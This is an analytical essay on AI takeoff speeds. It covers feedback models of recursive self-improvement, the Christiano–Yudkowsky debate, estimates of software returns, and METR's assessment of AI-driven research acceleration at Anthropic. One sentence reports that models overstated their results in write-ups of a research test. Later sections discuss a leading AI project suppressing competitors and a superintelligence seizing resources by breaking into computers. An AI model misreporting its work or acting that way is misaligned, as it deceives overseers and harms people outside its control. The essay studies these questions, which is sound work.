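Suppose that a small step in capability could make research 6% more productive, that half of this gain survives, and that the step makes further research 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 6/2, or 1.5. Research ends up about 1% faster, so the next step comes sooner. If the step had made research 4% harder, the reproduction number would be 0.75 and the next step would come later.

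When the reproduction number is below 1, the pile's neutron count levels off, but capability in the model keeps rising because people continue their research whether or not AI helps them much. Only the effect of any extra improvement fades. More money or more researchers speed everything up, but in the basic version of the model they don't change the reproduction number, so a company could make rapid progress for years without ever crossing 1.

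In Burtsev's main example, the reproduction number rises above 1 and then falls back below it. He sets present capability at 0 and the limit of the current way of doing research at 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. As capability x rises, χ climbs from one half towards 1, but hardness also rises, as 2/(1 − x). With a recursive gain of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes 1 when x is about 0.11, peaks at about 1.06, and drops below 1 again when x is about 0.30, well short of human-level AI.

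An observer would see almost nothing while this happened. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to affect later research. If one ignores this delay, his equations imply that progress is only about 2% faster at the second crossing than at the first, nearly five years earlier. Without the feedback, however, the growing difficulty of research would have slowed progress by nearly 40% over the same climb.

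He runs the model with several values of the recursive gain and leaves everything else the same.

| Recursive gain | Reproduction number at the start | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

The number rises above 1 during the simulation only when the gain is 3. With a gain of 0.5, it never reaches 1, though the feedback still makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. With gains of 6 and 15, it is above 1 from the first day, when human-level AI is still years away, so any crossing happened before the simulation began.

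No one has measured these values. Burtsev chose them to illustrate different patterns and set the 24-year baseline from expert surveys, so the years in the table are not forecasts. The quiet crossing depends less on his choices. When the reproduction number is exactly 1, an extra improvement neither grows nor fades, so just above 1 it grows very slowly. Each trip around the loop can multiply an advantage by at most the reproduction number. At 1.06 and half a year per trip, an advantage would take about six years to double, however much the company spent.

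### Is crossing 1 the event?

The crossing is in some ways a better candidate for "the event" than a visible jump. It marks a change in how the process works, and defining it doesn't require choosing a human level or a test score. A visible jump may reflect little more than a company's release schedule. If a laboratory makes ten small improvements in private and releases them together, outsiders see one large jump even though the progress was gradual.

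But the crossing is also easy to undo and may happen more than once. Burtsev points out that a new architecture or scientific idea could raise the limit on capability and push the reproduction number back up, so amplification could occur in several separate episodes. World population may already have gone through one such episode, in the long acceleration that ended around 1970, though few people would date a Singularity to its start.

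The crossing may not happen in any single laboratory either. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up improvements from the other worth another 0.4. Their combined number is 1.1, although each is below 1 alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations that are each below 1 alone but open with each other go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. The transition takes 6.1 years in a scenario with more secretive laboratories, even though one of them starts at exactly 1.

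The date of the crossing also depends on how one measures capability. Suppose two laboratories follow the same exponential curve, with one a month ahead. The leader's advantage keeps growing in raw terms, which looks like amplification, but stays constant on a logarithmic scale, which is exactly the borderline. Burtsev avoids this ambiguity by fixing a scale, based on the logarithm of what it costs to complete a set of tasks, but another scale would give a different date. Fermi did not have to choose a scale because neutrons can be counted.

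The reproduction number crossing 1 is therefore a good definition of when a particular loop starts to amplify, but a poor definition of the Singularity. A number that stayed near 4 for several years could change the world, but one that reached 1.06 and fell back would matter mainly for research management.

The pile's higher threshold seems closer to what most people have in mind, because beyond it the reaction's growth no longer depends on its slowest part. But that threshold is sharp only because neutrons come in two very different kinds, prompt and delayed. AI research has delays of every length, from the seconds an agent needs to edit its own scaffold to the years it takes to build a factory. The change to a faster loop could be spread over many small thresholds, none of which stands out.

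### What "slow takeoff" means

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the best-known attempt to make the argument about continuity testable. It defines a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, without using any measure of AI. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected a takeoff of this kind. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

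World output now doubles about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one year, it would have to grow by 100%. A slow takeoff could therefore begin with several years of growth at around six times the present rate. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts quotes, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be "moderate" for Bostrom.

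Christiano's definition tests the order in which things happen, so even a curve that goes to infinity can satisfy it. Suppose output is proportional to 1/(T − t), the singular curve from the growth equations, where T is the date at which output becomes infinite. Output doubles each time the remaining period halves. It doubles over the four years from T − 8 to T − 4, and then over the single year from T − 2 to T − 1. This is a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, although output becomes infinite only four years after the four-year doubling ends.

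Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, and often almost as useful. So somebody will probably have AI that can double the economy in four years before anyone has AI that can double it in one. The distinction matters for safety because, as Alexander explains, a slow takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was happening and give people time to test weaker systems, whereas a fast one would require them to have every precaution ready in advance.

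### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat. Hanson had earlier defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky, and Christiano had since become its leading defender, though he still thought there was about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

Christiano held that before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work this way, because there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He readily agreed that an almost critical nuclear pile had existed before the first critical one, about an hour earlier.

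The arithmetic partly supports both men. After 1,000 generations, a single neutron has on average about 0.37 descendants if k is 0.999 and 2.7 if k is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the figures are about 0.00005 and 22,000. The gap becomes huge only after thousands of generations. Ten thousand generations of prompt neutrons take less than a second, but a company that needed three months for each new model would take 250 years to produce a thousand models. So a gradual passage through 1 leads to an explosion only if k then rises well above 1 or the generations become extremely short.

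Christiano expected AI to take over research at a pace people could recognise. At some point AI would double the speed at which the whole field improves its systems. It might double that speed again six months later, and again three months after that. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when it is about as fast as they are. He argued that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would already have done so.

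Yudkowsky argued that a precursor can have most of a technology without having most of its effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their successful aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody released a cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought the decisive AI might similarly be an odd prototype from a part of the field where few people worked.

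This was one of the clearest points of disagreement. When Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the conversation that November, Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a crowded area of research, where many well-funded teams look for every small gain and so leave few large ones to find at once. He accepted that a large laboratory entering a field of lone programmers can leap ahead, which is how he explained DeepMind's success at Go. He therefore bases his expectation of smooth progress on competition and investment, with little reference to the mathematics of feedback.

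Yudkowsky complained more generally that smoothness is too easy to find. He wrote that there is "always some step of the process that you can point to" that is continuous, and that even as the world ended, someone could look back and find smooth underlying trend lines. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose intelligence triples every year on a scale that nobody has yet discovered. It earns a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, but transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200.

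OpenAI's GPT models, for example, mostly continued the existing trend on a standard test of how well language models predict text, but the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that nobody could tell from the scores which of them would correspond to a useful model. Yudkowsky called the gradualists' use of such trends a "shell game", in which they respond to a jump in the abilities people care about by pointing to a different quantity that rose smoothly, then tell the audience to expect smooth progress in the abilities too.

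Christiano thought this was "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast money, jobs or any benchmark, and if Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose others. In the September chat, Christiano told him that anyone who wants to say events have proved them right has "got to be able to say something in advance". He predicted that the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

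In the November conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari video games from far less experience than earlier programs, perhaps a quarter of what its predecessor needed. Yudkowsky at first thought that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. Christiano answered that progress on this benchmark had been about fourfold one year and twofold the next, and that few people worked on it, so another fourfold gain was only mildly surprising. Because they hadn't agreed on a prediction beforehand, the same result could count as a jump or as the continuation of a trend.

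Both complaints were fair. A smooth curve found afterwards is weak evidence of gradual change, because there are so many curves to choose from. But someone who expects a jump and will not say in which quantity has made a claim that is just as hard to test. The two men eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which Yudkowsky gave a slightly higher chance. Such a bet can show who judged the pace better, but an early win could come from either a jump or a steep, smooth climb.

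### One date or many

Companies train and release AI models one at a time, so progress cannot be continuous in the strict mathematical sense. People who call it continuous mean that each step is small compared with the total improvement. Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly in this sense, with the size of each visible step depending on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

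Continuous self-improvement can't leap from far below human ability to far above it with nothing in between, but it can still be very fast, happen entirely inside one company, and have a definite date. A quantity that rises smoothly from below a level to above it must equal that level at some moment, and if it never falls back, it crosses the level only once. A smooth rise in capability therefore gives a date for every threshold it passes.

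A smooth rise gives too many possible dates for the Singularity, because each definition picks out a different one. A true jump would carry AI past many thresholds at once, so people with quite different definitions would agree on the date. In a smooth rise, the speed determines how much the differences matter. In Burtsev's scenario with a recursive gain of 3, the dates for human-level AI and superintelligence would be almost 12 years apart. With a gain of 15, they would be about five months apart, but the crossing of 1 would still come at least four and a half years before either.

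## Do measurements so far point to a jump or to a steady speed-up?

Burtsev's dates depend on how strongly better AI speeds up the next round of research, and he chose the values for this effect only as illustrations. Economists have tried to estimate a similar quantity from the history of software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a time when AI does all the research on AI software and conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

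### What does a doubling of research buy?

Davidson's central question is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software has doubled, roughly, when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Economists call the number of doublings r, for returns. It differs from the exponent r in A′ = kA^r, although both have a threshold of 1.

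If r is 1, each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, which just makes up for new ideas being harder to find, so every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month and the number of chips stays fixed.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
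|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 1,500 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

Davidson's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which covers everything in the table. He started from computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research. He raised this figure because better training methods also make models more capable, and lowered it because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments. He treats values in the range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

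Even at the top of the range, software improves through a series of doublings, each faster than the last, rather than in a single leap. At the median, the second doubling takes only 11% less time than the first, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used such estimates to simulate what happens after full automation. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They also assumed that handing the research to AI immediately makes it somewhere between 2 and 32 times faster. This initial boost could be the most abrupt part of the process, but it would arrive gradually if companies automated one task after another over several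 years.

The data behind these claims are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for such an explosion, and identifies weak data and badly specified models as problems. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration and list measuring returns "off the balanced growth path" among the unsolved problems. Over the past decade, AI companies have added researchers, chips and money together. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips barely changed, and nobody has observed an industry where that happened.

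Software also develops alongside other fields. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model innovation as a network in which progress in one field can help research in others. Growth can then accelerate even if no single field has high enough returns on its own. The Forethought researchers gave their three loops better odds together than apart for the same reason. Even an accurate estimate of r for software therefore cannot settle the question.

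### Would a shortage of chips slow the loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a company had a million times more researchers but no more chips, most of them might just be waiting to run experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how fast research can go, however many researchers are added.

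If researchers and chips start out equally important and the elasticity is two-thirds, then under the standard formula infinitely many researchers would make progress only four times as fast. With an elasticity of one-half, they would make it twice as fast. The loop could still produce a noticeable step in the pace of research, but it would soon need more chips to go any further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the records of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. It came out above 1 when they counted computing power in the ordinary way, but below 1 when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these estimates, so the models allow either a strong acceleration or a brief one.

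### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence about a loop in operation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staff from METR worked with its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

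Outsiders can examine test scores more closely than the other evidence. No single test covers several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and recent ones pass nearly all of an easy one. Anthropic therefore combines hundreds of tests into one scale, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the company then fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the break in October 2025, METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

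Anthropic's own published figure had been about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models that METR included. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The ratio of the slope after a break to the slope before it can depend heavily on where the break is placed. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyzes the scores Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The second ratio comes from a rise of about 8 points in two months, which would previously have taken about six months.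 With so few models after the break, a single good one can make the trend look much steeper.

METR had more models to work with by the autumn. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also varied the statistical methods, tests and models, and that nearly every version of the analysis still gave a ratio of about two. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the change was a jump or a steady speed-up.

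Toby Ord interprets the scores as containing a jump, which Rodriguez considers the strongest challenge. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. With that gain removed, the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. Todd had similarly judged in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos. On this reading, progress sped up modestly, and most of the jump came from people's decision to train a bigger model.

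The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were only the evidence Anthropic allowed it to publish. He is right, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished evidence rules out Ord's version.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if better AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, each year now brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace, and a simple split attributes 0.8 of that extra year to AI and 0.2 to everything else.

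The timing fits this explanation. Rodriguez notes that the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none at the beginning of 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Most of the gain still came from people working with AI assistants. The loop is therefore recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but the narrow version, in which nobody directs the work, has not begun.

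Employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for the previous model a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a company doesn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast when its employees are 12 times as productive. METR's 2025 trial had already given it reason for caution. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster.

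Later models probably do make programmers faster, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but by then the trials had become unreliable, partly because programmers did not want to work without AI. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the increase still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagreed. In one standard model, if coding is a third of the work and becomes eight times as fast, output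 is multiplied by the cube root of eight, so it doubles.

These figures suggest that much of the gain in individual productivity does not become a gain for the company. Productivity rose twelvefold according to the polls, and code output rose eightfold, but progress on tests only doubled. Exaggeration explains some of the gap, and waiting for chips may explain some too. METR found no shortage of chips, data or algorithmic ideas that looked likely to prevent further progress within a year. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its final view.

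Most of the details are missing because Anthropic, which had the right to remove private information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even people who saw everything found the evidence hard to interpret, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

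The measured acceleration could be too high or too low. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly in 2023–2025 and then caught up with its rivals, in which case some of the acceleration will disappear once it has drawn level. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to grade. But it may miss important gains too, since AI's scores in mathematics have not sped up much even while AI has been solving Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Yudkowsky had this sort of case in mind when he complained about smooth curves.

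### Time horizons

METR also measures the time horizons of public models, in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Leading public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

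METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, based on models going back to 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes how METR revised its tasks in early 2026 and found faster growth from 2024 onwards. A tenfold rise each year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November estimate. The public record therefore shows one change of pace, around 2024, followed by fairly steady exponential growth. If a self-improvement loop were already making each doubling much shorter than the last, the doubling time should have fallen noticeably between those last two estimates.

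This evidence is also limited, because METR's tasks changed between estimates and the longest time horizons are the hardest to measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that an apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Public models may also lag behind the ones companies use internally.

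Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the earlier change of pace in four measures and found it in three. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The best description was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on small machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI could not establish which growth law the data followed, which is an example of the problem with finite data that Ord warns about.

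The 2025 acceleration is harder to interpret because it might have come from human design work, as the first reasoning models did. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning, the training method behind these models, takes up a large share of spending on computing power. Companies can increase that share quickly until then, but not beyond 100%.

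### Research without an answer key

Nearly all these measurements use tasks with checkable answers, but much of AI research consists of choosing a question and judging whether the result matters. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

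Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and their training data already included information about the human method. Such a test soon goes out of date because later models are trained on the answer. It also covers only one discovery, so the gap between 15% and 2% is weak evidence of which model is better at research.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another approach, in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

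The record of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, points the same way. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists four recent improvements that contestants made with AI systems, but it credits people with deeper ideas such as Muon, a training method that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in 2024. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of everyday work tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

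These results are evidence against a fully automatic loop already running in 2026, but they don't show that the remaining step will be gradual. By the arithmetic of Thorstad's bottleneck, research would go only twice as fast if AI did half of it instantly, ten times as fast if AI did 90%, and a hundred times as fast if AI did 99%. Under this simple assumption, a steady rise in automation speeds up research most at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that people do, which may well be the ones Epoch AI tested. A shortage of chips would make this final speed-up much smaller.

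### How often have technologies jumped?

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common jumps are. AI Impacts searched nearly forty trends, from the size of ships to the strength of explosives, for advances that brought at least ten years' progress at the earlier rate all at once. It found ten clear cases where the jump was worth more than a century of progress, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at a far higher temperature than any before it.

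About a third of the trends contained at least one of these very large jumps. The true frequency is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after someone had suggested that they contained a jump. Several of the ten cases look less impressive on another measure. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. A few jumps, such as the one in ship size with the steamship *Great Eastern*, happened mainly because someone paid for an unusually large version of something familiar. Mythos may be a small example of this, if Ord is right about the training run.

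No measured advance in AI since 2024 comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Mythos Preview put Anthropic about four months ahead of its earlier trend, if its gain was six months of progress in two. But a ten-year threshold suits slow technologies better than fast ones. Ten years of progress at the current rate would multiply a time horizon by about ten billion, so AI could change the world in a weekend without meeting the definition. The AI Impacts survey shows that large jumps happen and that most trends go long periods without them, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of one in AI.

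### Telling the patterns apart

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 15 points a year and then rises by 30 in a single year. At least three patterns fit these numbers.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A lasting speed-up | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A compounding loop | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

Anthropic's scores up to October 2026 cover roughly the first two columns. They show that the pace rose, and METR's other evidence makes it likely that AI was a large part of the reason. A lasting speed-up, perhaps with a jump from Mythos on top, is the simplest description of the measurements so far. But a compounding loop would look the same at this stage, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

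Scores within each year would help to distinguish a jump from a compounding loop. In a jump, most of the extra points arrive with one model, and later models return to the old rate of improvement. In a compounding loop, each new model shortens the wait for the next gain of the same size, even when spending on chips and staff grows no faster than before. Spending growth matters because a company that doubles its budget every few months can produce an accelerating curve without any feedback from AI.

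A more direct test would compare research teams that use the newest model with similar teams that use the previous one. The feedback is steady if each new model speeds up research by about the same percentage, and it is strengthening if that percentage grows from one model to the next. If it is strengthening, projections from past trends will underestimate later progress. In Anthropic's staff polls, the reported benefit doubled within a few months, which hints at this kind of growth, but a controlled comparison would need researchers willing to work without the newest model for several weeks.

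## Would a sudden takeoff that the outside world barely noticed count?

Outsiders know about the speed-up at Anthropic only because the company let METR study its internal data, and the published report leaves out most of the strongest evidence. A company that gave outsiders no access to its data could go through a much faster takeoff without the public knowing.

A short comment from 1998, apparently by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, describes a similar case, in which a small part of humanity passes "beyond view" while most people "will barely be aware". Those who left would still need supplies and protection from envious neighbours, and they could gain physical power only by dealing with everyone else. Benford expected the real changes to happen where the two groups met.

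He also argued that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because there will always be glitches and power failures. But a resistive term does this only if it eventually grows to match the feedback. If A′ = A² and A starts at 1, subtracting A/2 from the growth rate only delays the infinity from t = 1 to about t = 1.39, while subtracting A³/1,000 prevents it, and A levels off at 1,000. A takeoff in software might meet little resistance inside a data centre and a great deal as soon as it needed factories, permits or customers.

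Max More similarly distinguished superintelligence from its effects. He doubted that it would follow quickly from human-level AI, but he doubted even more that everything would then change within weeks. He wrote that "even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous". To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought a lone superintelligence would hardly speed up the economy.

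Arithmetic partly supports More's argument. A system that did the work of a million people would add less than 0.03% to a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. But this measures only the quantity of work, and a superintelligence might invent things that no number of people could. His argument is strongest for inventions that somebody has to manufacture and sell, and weaker for a system that can take what it needs without permission, for example by breaking into other people's computers.

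Michael Nielsen gave a different reason why life might go on much as before. He used "Dominant AI" for a system that takes control of every area where people care about being in charge. A superintelligence might not want to take control, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. It might also occupy a niche where it doesn't compete with people for resources. Nielsen called this case "Limited AI". Everybody might know about such a machine and still be largely unaffected by it. The people in Benford's comment are also largely unaffected, but they are largely unaware of the takeoff.

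A third possibility is Hal Finney's idea of laboratories advancing faster than society, where people know about the new technology and feel its effects unevenly. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he called this "social shear", after the strain in a solid whose parts move at different speeds, and suggested that such strain often resolves in unfortunate ways. Social shear could therefore be hard to miss even if it were slow to appear in the economic statistics.

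### Could one project pull far ahead?

A takeoff could most easily escape notice if it happened in one place. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether this was likely. Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which has found tools that help improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements to itself. Eventually its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

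Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

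Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed for another reason. He stressed how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. By contrast, the ancestors of humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because useful new genes in one line could not reach the other. A takeoff is more likely to be local if improvements build up faster than they spread to others.

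Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which only a few projects lead the field and all keep their research secret. Their systems are so different that none can use another's improvements. One project makes a basic discovery and starts to improve itself very quickly, while its nearest rival is seven days behind. The value of those seven days depends on the speed of growth. If both projects follow the same exponential curve, the leader's advantage is as follows.

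| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a seven-day lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3% |
| 1 month | 17% |
| 1 week | 2 times |
| 1 day | 128 times |
| 6 hours | About 270 million times |

A lead like this doesn't last by itself, because a week later the rival reaches the point where the leader is now. Yudkowsky's leader stays ahead because it uses its advantage to shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. A leader that did nothing, perhaps to stay secret, could soon have an equal.

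In 2008 Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. Some advance smoothly enough that nobody pulls far ahead even if competitors share nothing. In others, one competitor will dominate unless competitors share their advances. In the steepest, a single discovery can let one competitor take over even if everyone has shared everything until then. He placed AI in this last group. Hanson answered that any technology can look like a race for total victory if people expect others to treat it as one, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that AI was special. This was a fair demand, and pointing to feedback in general doesn't meet it, because economies contain feedback too.

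### Why the gains might spread

Hanson said that competitors tend to stay close together if information leaks, if they share technical standards, if they depend on one another's products and if quality comes from many small choices instead of a few crucial ones. He thought that farming and industry had led to less unequal outcomes than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily.

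He also criticised "dreams of autarky", his term for visions of the future in which small groups are implausibly self-sufficient. He argued that the idea of a local singularity assumes that a small group can keep making progress in its own field without advances from elsewhere, and that progress in that field alone is enough to take over the world. An unnoticed takeoff requires only the first assumption, because a laboratory could build a superintelligence by itself and still lack the factories, money or allies to do much with it.

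Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of Hanson's case. Hanson describes a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new AI design, keeps it secret, and within days or months has an AI that is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. He thought this looked like a "super-villain comic book plot", and objected that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, that better hardware seemed to drive better algorithms, and that most progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

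These are good reasons to doubt that an unknown genius will take over the world from a garage. They are weaker reasons to doubt a takeoff inside a leading AI company, which already has thousands of specialists and enormous numbers of chips. Such a company can collect the thousands of small insights that Engelbart's team lacked. But its rivals use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so Hanson's point about leaks still applies.

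Trade also discourages secrecy about ordinary innovations. Yudkowsky used the example of the novelist Stephen King, who earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. But he argued that the incentive reverses if a discovery pays off quickly enough. If someone found a trick that produced superintelligence in five seconds, no buyer could offer as much as they would gain by keeping quiet for those five seconds. He leaned towards a local takeoff mainly because he expected very high returns. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, which made him take Hanson's alternative more seriously.

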